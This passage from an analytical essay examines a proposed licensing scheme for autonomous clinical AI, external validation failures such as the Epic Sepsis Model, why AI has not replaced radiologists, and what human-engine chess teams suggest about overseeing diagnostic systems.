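Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors will improve on AI, but together with the economist Alon Bergman they have proposed a way to regulate AI that works without doctors. Their paper, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, appeared in *JAMA* online in April 2026 and in print in May. It covers systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

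Bergman described to Penn LDI how an AI could be licensed, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, much as a newly qualified doctor does, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined range of work there. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. The licence would last a year or two, and the clinic would keep monitoring the system and refer serious cases to a person.

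A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department would run the scheme, and fees from developers would pay for it. People would oversee the machine by deciding what it may do and withdrawing its licence if results are poor, rather than by taking part in each decision. They can do this without being able to diagnose patients as accurately as the machine, provided they find out how the patients fare.

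The exams are probably the weakest part. They are useful for doctors because a person who passes usually also has abilities the exams don't measure, such as noticing that a patient has turned grey, but a language model can pass without those abilities. The supervised period is a better test, but a few hundred cases cannot rule out rare and dangerous mistakes. Developers also replace their models so often that a licence could outlast the model it was issued for, unless each major update required new tests.

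Bergman would therefore require hospitals to test systems on their own patients, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at a Michigan hospital system and performed far worse than the developer's figures had suggested.

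In the rural clinic, the AI does the work of a doctor who has already left. Bergman argues that AI that only makes existing doctors faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. If the alternative is weeks of waiting, a machine could help patients even if it were less accurate than a doctor, so premise 1 isn't needed to justify using it. The danger is that a hospital that could afford doctors might use the same argument to avoid hiring them.

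### The radiologists who were supposed to disappear

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

The ten years are now over, and the United States is still training radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa (2025) reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, and hospitals had an unusually high number of radiology vacancies. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be with You Soon*, Steve Lohr (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more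 than 400, while using hundreds of AI models. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Mousa offers several explanations. Most tools look for one or a few conditions, and many lose accuracy in new hospitals. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let them work alone. One study she cites found that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and supervising scans. The shortage also has causes largely unrelated to AI. An ageing population needs more scans, and the number of training places limits how quickly the profession can grow.

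AI can even create work, because doctors may order more scans if each one is quicker and cheaper to read. Suppose AI halves the time a scan takes to read. Radiologists will have as much reading to do as before if the number of scans doubles, and less if it grows by only half. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the total number of scans grew far less than the number each radiologist read, so demand did not keep up there. The radiologists may have moved to other work, but rising demand is not guaranteed to protect jobs.

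The employment figures count against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. They are much weaker evidence against premise 1, because hospitals can keep hiring radiologists for reasons unrelated to who reads images better. According to epocrates, the *JAMA* essay excludes radiology from its forecast on the ground that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there. Even Emanuel and his co-authors expect radiology, which Hinton predicted ten years ago would be the first specialty to disappear, to do best with people and AI together.

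### What chess can show

Emanuel and his co-authors also point to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards people working with chess engines could still beat engines playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against strong engines and grandmasters who also used engines. According to the essay, AI alone had overtaken even the best human-engine teams by 2017.

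The evidence for that date is weak. An engine called Zor reportedly won a 2017 online tournament that also included human-engine teams, but one tournament cannot establish a general rule. Correspondence chess provides more games, because its rules allow engines and give players days to choose a move. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This suggests that people with engines rarely find a winning idea that their opponents' engines miss, but it doesn't show that an engine alone would beat them. A person now probably adds very little to a modern engine's play.

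*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared chess tournaments for people, engines and human-engine teams. Skill at ordinary chess did not explain who did well in the team tournaments, where skill at working with engines mattered more. If medicine is similar, the best diagnostician may not be the best person to oversee a diagnostic system.

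Chess differs from medicine in ways that favour the machine. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning, the result is known at the end of every game, and an engine can practise against itself millions of times. A patient choosing between surgery and monitoring has no such fixed goal. The engine also has complete information about the board, so the human player has no evidence to add. In medicine, that is true mainly when a doctor and a machine receive the same written case, as they do in many of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay. Those studies are more like chess than like work on a ward, where the doctor can examine the patient and ask her what she wants.
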